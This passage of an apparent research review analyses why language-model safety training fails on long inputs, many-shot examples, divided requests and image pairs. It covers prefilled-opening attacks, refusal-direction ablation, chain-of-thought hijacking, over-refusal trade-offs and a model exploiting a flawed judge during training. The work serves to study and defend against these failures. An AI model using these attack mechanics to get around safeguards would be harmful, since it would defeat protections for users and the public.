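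Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, the version before safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal follows such an opening.

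The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening).

Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.9. It then gives a full harmful answer with probability 0.54. Safety training that lowers the first probability to 0.001 lowers the overall probability to 0.0009, an excellent result on a test with short requests. But if the second probability stays at 0.9, anything that gets the model to begin the harmful answer again will usually get it to finish.

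To test this, Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. It gave harmful answers 42 percent of the time after five tokens and 57 percent after 40. They then trained the model on another 256 harmful requests. In about half of this training, the refusal began up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer. The two rates fell to 2.8 and 4.5 percent, with little loss of quality on ordinary tasks. This is causal evidence that shallow training leaves models vulnerable to supplied openings.

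The researchers think that nothing in ordinary safety training pushes its effects past the start of a response. People who write example answers rarely stop halfway through a harmful one to refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful text that raters would penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that early tokens influence all later ones, so training has a stronger effect on them.

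In one experiment, they compared Llama 3.1 8B with its base model as it generated an answer, and lowered the probability of tokens that the base model preferred throughout the answer. Forced openings then succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, down from 47.5 percent, and most scores on ordinary tasks changed by less than two points. This confirms that later tokens matter, but they would also matter if Qi and colleagues were right about the cause and Bach and colleagues were wrong.

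Both studies used short requests, so applying them to larger inputs takes some inference. Repeated examples fit the explanation well. Each one shows an answer with a compliant opening, and a model that copies this opening has passed the point where its safety training is strongest. Retrieved documents may work in a similar way, because "According to the documents" is a natural start to an answer. With a divided request, the first step of the procedure may be harmless and the dangerous details may come later. But the explanation covers only where in the answer the protection lies, so it doesn't account for why pages of random words would make a model less likely to open with a refusal.

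It also fits reasoning models less well, because their first words belong to the reasoning trace. In one published trace, GPT-oss-20b reversed its reasoning several times before it refused, so its safety training evidently affected tokens far beyond the first few. Developers can also change which parts of the output safety training affects. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before its answer. The differences between the trained and untrained models then spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and fade during the answer.

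### A weaker refusal signal

A model's internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers can record this list for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is called a refusal direction. If v is the refusal direction and h is the activity for a new input, the strength of the refusal signal is

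R = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), which scales to (1, 0), so R is the first number, which averages 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, tested this signal, called the refusal direction, in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. When they removed the direction from the model's activity, its rate of harmful answers rose from 11 to 91 percent. When they added it while the model read harmless requests, the model answered 1 percent of them instead of 94 percent. Refusal in this model therefore depends heavily on the signal.

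Zhao and colleagues then tested whether long, harmless reasoning lowers R. The model worked on a puzzle before it came to the request, and the researchers cut off its reasoning at six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, R fell for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. In Qwen3-14B, attention to the harmful words relative to the puzzle also fell as the reasoning grew. Switching off six of the attention heads that showed this decline lowered R more than switching off six random heads. Zhao and colleagues call the process refusal dilution, and it resembles the dilution that *LongGuard* found in safety filters.

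These experiments show that length lowers the signal, that particular heads support it, and that refusals mostly disappear without it. They don't show that raising the signal again would restore refusals after long reasoning. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, did a comparable repair on compressed inputs. Compression gives the model less to process by replacing a text with a more compact internal representation. The compressed representations kept enough meaning to reconstruct the text accurately, but the models refused less often and their activity along the refusal direction fell. Adjusting the compressed representation, without retraining, brought refusals back almost to the original rate.

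This result shows that a model can keep the meaning of a request and lose part of its tendency to refuse it. It is not evidence about length, because compression makes an input smaller. The repair needs a check for over-refusal, since adding the refusal direction to Qwen3-14B made the model refuse nearly everything.

Companies can also save memory by rounding the intermediate results a model stores for every token it has read, and this has a similar effect. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, tests such rounding on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. With coarse rounding, Mistral 7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 percent. A company that rounds more coarsely to fit longer inputs into memory could therefore weaken refusal without noticing any change in general quality.

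If harmless text weakens the signal that triggers refusal, refusals should decline steadily as filler is added. This happened to the Llama 3.1 models in *LongSafety*, but the GPT models lost most of their safety within the first 500 words. Results with repeated examples fit better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues saw internal activity shift towards the harmless pattern as examples accumulated, though this is only a correlation.

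R may also measure typical wording rather than harm. *False Sense of Security* examined classifiers that detect malicious requests from a model's internal activity, and found that they had learned typical instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. A refusal direction also comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, so a low R for a divided request might mean only that the usual words are missing.

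### Reasoning about the request or about something else

Zhao and colleagues' long-puzzle attack succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of 100 harmful requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. This seems to contradict the results for GPT-oss-120b, which answered divided requests safely far more often when it reasoned more.

The difference probably comes from what the models reasoned about. GPT-oss-120b reasoned about the request itself, while the models in the attack spent much of their reasoning on a puzzle unrelated to harm. Another model also kept rewriting each attack prompt based on whether the target had refused, so the attack's success rates don't reflect length alone.

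The direct evidence that longer reasoning leads to harmful answers is weaker. The reasoning model s1-32B complied with 27 percent of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51 percent when it reasoned as usual, and 80 percent when the prompt encouraged very long reasoning. That encouragement could itself have made the model more compliant. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72, 76 and 68 percent of the time at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, but the largest difference is only four of 50 requests.

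In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) show that the written reasoning affects refusal separately from the internal signal. They altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to turn its refusals into compliance. This worked in 39 percent of cases when they left the original reasoning trace in place, 70 percent when they removed it, and 94 percent when the model wrote a new trace under the altered activity. About half of this last effect remained when they kept the new trace but stopped altering the activity.

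A reasoning trace that discusses the harm in a request can therefore support a refusal even when the internal signal is weak. Thousands of tokens about a puzzle don't support a refusal, and a trace that works out a harmful procedure may support compliance. This would explain why the effect of extra reasoning depends on its content, which a fading signal alone can't explain.

### Solving the task and judging it

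Reasoning traces give some support to the idea that solving a task competes with judging whether it is harmful. Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-oss-20b's responses to requests split into fragments within texts of 16,000 tokens. At low reasoning effort, 7 percent of the responses were safe. In 73 percent, the model combined the fragments without recognising the aim as harmful, and in another 20 percent it answered with a warning. At high effort, 76 percent were safe, and the model failed to recognise the harm in 13 percent.

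These figures would look the same if there were no competition and a longer trace just gave the model more chances to notice the harm. Task difficulty is a better test. If combining fragments uses up capacity that the model needs for judgement, responses should be much less safe when the fragments are harder to combine. Across the 15 models, without filler, safe responses fell from 100 percent for explicit requests to 60 percent for two fragments that simply complete each other. The harder forms, with a chain of references or a missing link, scored 54 and 52 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from dividing the request at all, and the extra difficulty lowered the rate by at most 8 more points.

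Competition can also occur without a hidden aim, as when an unrelated puzzle made the *DMN* image attack more successful. These results suggest that competition contributes to the failures but isn't the main reason divided requests succeed. It may matter more when a model can do little reasoning, since GPT-oss-120b at low reasoning effort did worst on the hardest combinations. The narrower attention during harmful answers to sets of images is only a correlation, so it is weak evidence for competition.

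### Stated and inferred harm

Dividing a request in even the simplest way causes a large loss of safety, which suggests that models learned to judge requests as stated. In texts of 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b correctly worked out all the harmless aims with a missing link, but gave safe answers to only 40 percent of the harmful ones. It could evidently infer an aim from fragments, but often failed to judge that aim as it judged an explicit request. Fu and colleagues kept the final question constant, so the form of the request clearly caused the loss, though the details that the fragments supply could be part of the cause.

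Pictures allow a separate test because they can show harm without words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired a neutral request to list the steps of an activity with different images. All ten models refused more often when the image contained a written harmful request than when it showed the harmful subject. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89 percent of the written requests and 58 percent of the pictures. Some of this gap may arise because a picture can be open to a harmless interpretation.

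Li and colleagues also searched the models for safety neurons, which are single numbers in the internal computation that affect refusal. They tested each candidate by replacing its value with its average for safe requests. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model for text, less than 0.01 percent of the total. Using the same method with a somewhat wider search, they found between zero and nine for images.

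The table shows how much refusals changed when the researchers suppressed each group of neurons. Each figure is an average over the models in which they found that kind of neuron.

| Input | Text neurons suppressed (points) | Image neurons suppressed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request, with or without an image | −43 | about +1 |
| Neutral request with a harmful picture | −20 | +5 |

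Refusing a harmful picture therefore depends partly on the neurons that support refusal of harmful text. Images have no comparable group of neurons of their own, and their safety signal seems to be spread over many more parts of the model. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing five directions had nearly the full effect for text, while the effect for images kept growing as up to 50 were removed.

This is causal evidence that refusal depends more on words than on pictures. However, Li and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the first token of a refusal, so some may control the wording of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. In some models, suppressing the neurons mainly removed standard refusal phrases. The tests also used only one image at a time. If the result extends to sets of images, it would help to explain why models miss harm that lies in the relation between several pictures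 and that no single word or image expresses.

### Ability that raises and then lowers risk

A model can't answer a harmful request that it doesn't understand. If u is the share of inputs a model understands, and c is the share of those that it answers harmfully, then

share of harmful answers = u × c.

The Base64 test shows how greater ability can raise this share. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear reply to 29 of the 32 coded requests, refused two and answered one. GPT-4 understood all 32 and answered 11. Both models answered about a third of the requests they understood, so the eleven-fold increase in answers came from better understanding. Three understood requests are too few to estimate GPT-3.5's rate reliably, but they illustrate how a model can become more dangerous without becoming more willing to help. Similarly, larger Claude 2.0 models needed fewer examples before a many-shot attack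 worked.

The risk falls again only if c falls, and greater ability doesn't guarantee that. Mathematical ability didn't predict how safely models handled divided requests. The models also differ in size, developer and training, so this evidence is correlational, but it fits the simpler account that ability raises u and safety training lowers c.

The reasoning-effort experiments are more informative because they compare a model with itself. More reasoning lowered c for the GPT-oss models, so ability can improve safety when the model uses it to judge the request. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode a coded request can't flag it, and likewise a filter that can't combine fragments will miss the aim they imply.

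### Predictions and findings

Each cell of the table gives a prediction, followed by how well it fits the findings.

| Explanation | Added filler | Repeated examples | Divided content | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | Most loss with the least familiar text: poor fit | Loss unless training included similar examples: good fit | Loss: good fit | No clear prediction |
| Safety in the first words | Loss only if the filler changes the opening: untested | Loss: good fit | Loss if the answer opens harmlessly: untested | No clear prediction |
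| Weaker refusal signal | Loss grows with length: fits some models | Loss grows with the number of examples: good fit | Loss grows with filler: fits most models | Loss: fits only unrelated reasoning |
| Solving competes with judging | Little loss if the task is easy: poor fit for documents | Little loss: poor fit | Much more loss for harder combinations: weak fit | Gain: fits reasoning about the request |
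| Stated but not inferred harm | No loss: fits unrelated books, not on-topic documents | No loss: poor fit | Loss: good fit | Gain if the reasoning states the aim: good fit |
| Ability raises, then lowers risk | Weak models fail to answer: fits some models | More able models are more vulnerable at first: fits older models | Risk rises, then falls: mixed | Risk rises, then falls: only the fall appears |

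The explanations can be true at the same time because they concern different steps. To refuse a request that is split up across a long text, a model has to find the fragments, infer the aim, recognise it as harmful and begin a refusal. Many examples of compliance interfere mostly with the last step, while splitting the request makes the harm harder to recognise. The effect of relevant filler is the hardest to explain, because the request remains in plain words and a paragraph of filler is too short to dilute it much. Competing objectives are the most plausible cause of that effect.

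Researchers could separate several of these explanations by measuring the refusal signal, R, for all four forms of Fu and colleagues' requests. If R were as high for the fragments as for the explicit request and the model still answered, the model would have detected the harm but failed at a later step, such as the opening of the answer. If R were low, researchers could raise it and count how many refusals returned. They would also need to raise it for harmless requests split in the same way, because a signal strong enough to stop every harmful answer might stop harmless ones too.

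## Does training on larger inputs close the gap?

Training on long texts or pairs of images makes models safer on similar inputs, and in some tests almost perfectly safe. But the published experiments don't show that it closes the transfer gap, because they rarely test the same requests in both a smaller and a larger form. Training on smaller inputs that cover the right subjects or explain the danger well also produces much of the gain.

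### Long texts in the training data

*LongSafety* (2024), a paper by Huang and colleagues that shares its name with the test discussed earlier, presents a safety training set for long inputs. The set's 17,000 examples average 40,900 tokens, and each consists of a long text, a request and a safe answer. In most tasks, the text is harmless and only the request is a problem. For example, a request for reasons to hate a political cause follows an encyclopedia article about that cause. Other tasks hide a harmful statement in a long text or use many-shot attacks with up to 200 conversations.

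The researchers trained six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested the models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The options are typically an answer based on misunderstanding the task, one based on overlooking the relevant information, one that acknowledges the danger but helps anyway, and a safe one. On average, the models chose the safe option 44.9 percent of the time before training and 52.6 percent after. Qwen2.5 7B improved most, from 51.4 to 66.5 percent. Average scores on ordinary tasks rose slightly for all six models, with both short and long texts.

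Before training, the models chose an option that showed awareness of the danger 67 percent of the time, and this rose only to 71 percent after training. Most of the gain therefore came from the models choosing a safe response more often when they noticed the danger.

Huang and colleagues trained two of the models on different safety data to find out whether short examples would have been enough. Every trained version in the table also learned from the same amount of ordinary long-text tasks.

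| Safety examples in training | Llama 3.1 8B, safe choices (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, safe choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| Short examples from HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| Short examples from BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| New questions without their long texts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| New questions with their long texts | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Training on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, two widely used collections of short safety examples, made little difference. Training on the new questions without their long texts produced nearly two thirds of the full gain. Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety examples and ordinary long-text training can't replace long safety examples. The final scores support this, but the content of the questions seems to have mattered more than the length of the texts.

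The long texts themselves added 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. Differences this size on 1,000 questions are close to what chance could produce, though chance is a less likely explanation because both models improved. Other changes to the training data had effects nearly as large. For example, adding the ordinary long-text tasks to the long safety examples raised Llama's score by about 4 points and lowered Qwen's by about 3.

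The comparison may also understate the value of short examples. In one task, the model must use a text to answer which crimes a character has committed. Without the text, the question makes no sense and probably teaches the model little. A short extract containing the relevant passage would be a better control.

Training on long texts also helped the models resist short attacks. On SALAD-Bench, a collection of short harmful requests strengthened with attack methods, the six models' average score rose from 17 to 47. The gain on long texts was only 8 points, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. Training on larger inputs could make a model safer on both short and long inputs but still widen the transfer gap, if safety on short inputs improved more. The other *LongSafety* could show whether this happened, because it tests each instruction with and without its text.

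### Pairs of images with written reasoning

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 4,000 harmful requests with two images each. A larger model wrote the answers, which describe both images, explain the danger of combining them as the request suggests, and end with a safe response. The researchers added 500 ordinary questions to preserve the models' general ability.

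The 2,185 test cases also have two images each, but their text sounds neutral. In one, the model sees a lit candle and a burning room and has to say how the object in the first image could cause the event in the second. Before training, InternVL2.5 8B explained how the candle could set the room on fire. After training, it warned of the danger and gave fire safety advice. In the 510 hardest cases, neither image shows anything harmful. A camera and a bedroom, for instance, can together suggest secret filming.

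The table gives the share of harmful answers in the hard cases after different kinds of safety training.

| Safety examples in training | Qwen2-VL 7B (%) | MiniCPM-V 2.6 (%) | LLaVA-OneVision 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 89.4 | 93.9 | 79.4 |
| Text requests | 42.4 | 39.0 | 55.5 |
| Single images, answers with reasoning | 22.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| Two images, answers with reasoning | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

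For the models Ding and colleagues trained, most of the improvement didn't require training on several images. Training on single-image examples with reasoning produced 72 to 81 percent of the reduction that training on two-image examples did. Ding and colleagues still stress that safety learned from single images doesn't carry over well to several.

The two-image training set had two other advantages over the single-image set. It contained about twice as many harmful examples, and its examples were made with the same process and image generator as the test cases. The near-perfect scores may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of material. On 100 test cases with real photographs, the trained models gave harmful answers at most 2 percent of the time, so their low rate of harmful answers didn't depend on the look of the generated images. However, the researchers paired these photographs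 with text from existing test cases.

Further experiments on InternVL2.5 8B tested the effects of the images and the reasoning separately. Before training, the model gave harmful answers in 84.5 percent of the hard cases. Training on the original requests as text only, with the harm stated in words, lowered this to 40.4 percent, and training with the images lowered it to 0.2 percent. When the researchers rewrote the answers to begin with "I'm sorry", the rate fell to zero. The images did much more than the style of the answers to reduce harmful responses, though the style mattered for harmless requests.

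These experiments don't show whether the model needed to train on two separate images. Joining each pair side by side into one picture would change only the number of images. If training on the joined pictures worked as well, the model would have learned to interpret combinations of objects rather than sets of images.

Prompting was much less effective than this training. When Ding and colleagues told Qwen2-VL 7B to check whether each input was safe before answering, its rate of harmful answers in the easier cases fell only from 90 to 71 percent. Asking it to think step by step, without mentioning safety, raised the rate to 96 percent. The reminder that Fu and colleagues added to divided text requests worked much better, but they tested it on more capable models.

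### Inputs unlike the training examples

A model might learn to handle only the lengths and tasks in its training data. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested with limits of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. The average gain was between 7.7 and 7.8 points at each limit. These similar gains don't establish complete carry-over to longer texts, because the test texts average only 41,900 tokens and raising the limit to 128,000 probably left most of them unchanged. Padding every text to 128,000 tokens with filler would be a more demanding test.

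The models gained an average of 11.9 points on tasks that were absent from the training data, compared with 1.3 on the tasks they had trained on. If they had only memorised the training tasks, one would expect the opposite. However, the new tasks include requests to explain how a criminal in a novel escaped the law, or to plan a murder in the role of the victim, and the safe option for these is usually a refusal. The familiar tasks include medical exam questions, where a refusal doesn't help. The training may therefore have made the models more likely to choose a refusal whenever one was available.

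The models gained least when only part of the text was harmful, about 2 points on average, compared with 11 or 12 when the request or the whole text was harmful. Llama 3.2 3B became less safe on these partly harmful texts, falling from 52.5 to 43.5 percent. This group is the closest to dilution, so the weak result suggests that more long examples alone may not solve dilution, at least with this mixture of tasks.

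Safety learned from pairs of images carried over to some smaller inputs. On *MM-SafetyBench*, which has one image per question, training lowered InternVL2.5 8B's rate of harmful answers from 15.6 to 0.5 percent. On text requests with added attack text, the rate fell from 21.3 to 8.1 percent. The model still became safer on privacy and self-harm when Ding and colleagues removed all examples about those subjects from the training data.

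The test cases with several images all had exactly two, as in training, so they don't show whether the trained models are safe on larger sets. A request spread over six photos, or two relevant photos among 50 others, might still get a harmful answer. The long-text training also leaves out requests that are harmful only when parts of the text are combined. Some of its texts contain several harmful statements, but each is harmful by itself, so a model can learn to spot them without combining anything. The studies on training against many-shot attacks are also limited, because they include few tests with far more examples than the training used.

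### Harmless requests

Training on harmful examples can make a model refuse harmless requests, and scores on ordinary tasks may not reveal this. Huang and colleagues report those scores but no separate test of harmless requests about sensitive documents. A lawyer's request to summarize a fraud case resembles the safety examples more than a student's science question does. The lack of harm to general ability is therefore weak evidence that the model would answer the lawyer.

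Ding and colleagues tested over-refusal on MOSSBench, a collection of 300 harmless requests with images that may look dangerous. InternVL2.5 8B refused 5.7 percent of them before training and 20.3 percent after training on pairs of images. Refusals rose further with earlier safety data, to 26.7 percent after training on text and 87.3 percent after training on VLGuard, a set of single images with harmful and harmless requests. The increase after training on image pairs is still a substantial trade-off, though the researchers describe their method as free of trade-offs because the model's average score for general ability rose from 60.5 to 61.3 percent.

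Another test, MSSBench, pairs the same harmless-sounding question with images of both safe and unsafe situations. The model should help in the safe situations and give a warning in the unsafe ones. A model that always helps scores 100 percent on the safe situations and zero on the unsafe ones, for an average of 50 percent. The table gives the results for InternVL2.5 8B.

| Safety examples in training | Correct in safe situations (%) | Correct in unsafe situations (%) | Average (%) |
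|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 99.7 | 3.0 | 51.3 |
| Single images, simple refusals | 63.3 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| Single images, answers with reasoning | 88.3 | 35.4 | 61.9 |
| Two images, answers beginning with an apology | 43.7 | 72.7 | 58.2 |
| Two images, answers with reasoning | 87.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 |

The averages for the four kinds of training differ by less than six points. The largest change was in how readily the model helped, whether the situation was safe or unsafe. Training on pairs of images with reasoning gave the best average, but the model still missed the danger in 60 percent of the unsafe situations. Since it scored almost perfectly on the researchers' own test, this suggests that it learned only a limited general ability to reason about danger in images.

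The scoring may understate that ability slightly. In one safe case, a user asked how to improve a tennis grip, and the image showed a young child on a court. The trained model gave useful advice and mentioned protective gear, but the judge marked the answer wrong because it included a warning. Ding and colleagues found other errors of this kind but don't say how many.

Training on simple refusals also made models more likely to refuse a request just because it came with an image. After training on single images with simple refusals as answers, Qwen2-VL 7B refused 17.6 percent of MSSBench's safe requests when they were given as text alone, but 42.2 percent when a blank white image was added. A model trained on long harmful texts could similarly learn to refuse texts because they are long. Matching each harmful training example with a harmless one of equal size would help to prevent this, and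 testing on long harmless texts would show whether it had worked.

### Training on matched versions

Training could target the gap directly by including several versions of each request. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, using versions that differ in wording and format. They don't vary the length or use images, but their method could in principle be applied to small and large versions of the same request.

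Some versions present a request as a multiple-choice question, so a simple rule can check whether the model picked the safe option. The researchers use these versions as anchors. Other versions are open-ended and often use common jailbreak techniques, so another model has to judge the answers. A model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Let A be the share of unsafe answers to the anchors and O the share for the open-ended versions. (The paper uses average negative rewards, but the argument is the same.) A common way to make a model behave similarly in both is to minimise

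(A + O)/2 + (λ/4)(A − O)²,

where λ sets the importance of the difference. The trouble is that the difference also shrinks if the model becomes less safe on the anchors. Suppose A is 0.05 and O is 0.45. Raising A by 0.01 adds 0.005 to the average but reduces the penalty by about 0.002λ. If λ is larger than 2.5, the total therefore improves when the model gets worse.

The new method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), minimises

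(A + O)/2 + λ(O − A*)²

instead. A* is the current value of A, which the training treats as a fixed number when it calculates the penalty. The penalty now gives the model no reason to get worse on the anchors, only to bring O closer to A*. It also works in the other direction. If O falls below A*, the penalty pushes it back up, on the assumption that the model has fooled the judge. This protects against false progress but could also undo real progress.

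The model writes three answers to each of several versions of a request. The training program compares the average reward for the anchors with the average reward for each open-ended version. It then adds a correction, based on the difference, to the usual reward-based training. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B this way on safety, moral and mathematical questions. The table shows the safety results for new prompts, which the researchers made with different models and methods than the training prompts.

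| Model or training method | Prompts answered safely (%) | Requests answered safely in every version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-based training | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| With the common penalty | 62.3 | 8.8 |
| With AIR | 88.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 85.1 | 26.5 |

These percentages fit 102 requests with about four versions each. After ordinary training, 88 requests failed in at least one version, but only 110 of the 408 prompts failed, so at least 66 requests must have failed in exactly one version. The model could usually answer a request safely but didn't do so in every version, which is the inconsistency the method is meant to correct. GPT-5.2's results are also a reason for caution about multiple-choice tests such as Huang and colleagues', because a safe response in one format doesn't guarantee a safe response in another.

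In one experiment, AIR also helped when the researchers deliberately used a bad judge, which gave open-ended answers full marks for containing phrases such as "I am sorry", regardless of the rest of the answer. According to a stronger judge, ordinary training made the model little safer despite the high marks, while AIR still made it safer. This could help with long inputs, where answers are harder to judge.

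Developers could adapt the method by using short requests as anchors and the same requests in long texts or sets of images as the other versions. If A and O are the unsafe shares for the anchors and the other versions, then the transfer gap G is O − A, and the penalty becomes λG². The common penalty could reduce G by making a model less safe on short requests, which AIR's penalty does not encourage.

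The results may not be as good for length as for wording. A model can't respond consistently to a request it fails to find or piece together, and each training step would require several answers to very long inputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues don't report a test of over-refusal. Refusing every long text would also remove the gap, so the training would need to include harmless requests in both short and long form and reward the model for answering them.

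### What developers report

Meta reports training Llama 3 against many-shot attacks, which are one kind of larger input. For newer models, the main public sources are system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The summaries in these cards usually group results by type of conversation.

In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In conversations with several turns, it did about as well as Mythos 5. These results also apply to the model behind Fable, since Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains this for the newer pair. In the card for Claude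 Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports high rates of harmless answers to harmful single-turn requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

A single turn can be one sentence or a 300-page document, and ten short turns may contain less text than one email, so the number of turns doesn't measure input size. We therefore can't infer from good results on single-turn requests how a model handles a harmful request in a long file.

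OpenAI's reported improvements are closer to the problem of inferred aims. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context and the user makes no explicit harmful request. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI says its safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations. Both changes could help with fragments scattered over a large input. But context can also mean a user's earlier remarks or apparent state of mind, so these statements don't show how well the model would do on a test like Fu and colleagues'.

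OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to resist attacks better. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain shows that training can improve refusals a lot in one generation of models, but jailbreaks can be short or long, so the overall rate doesn't isolate the effect of input size. OpenAI cautions in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

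Developers could measure the gap by placing each single-turn request they already use in a long document, a folder of files and a set of photos, then doing the same with harmless requests on similar subjects.
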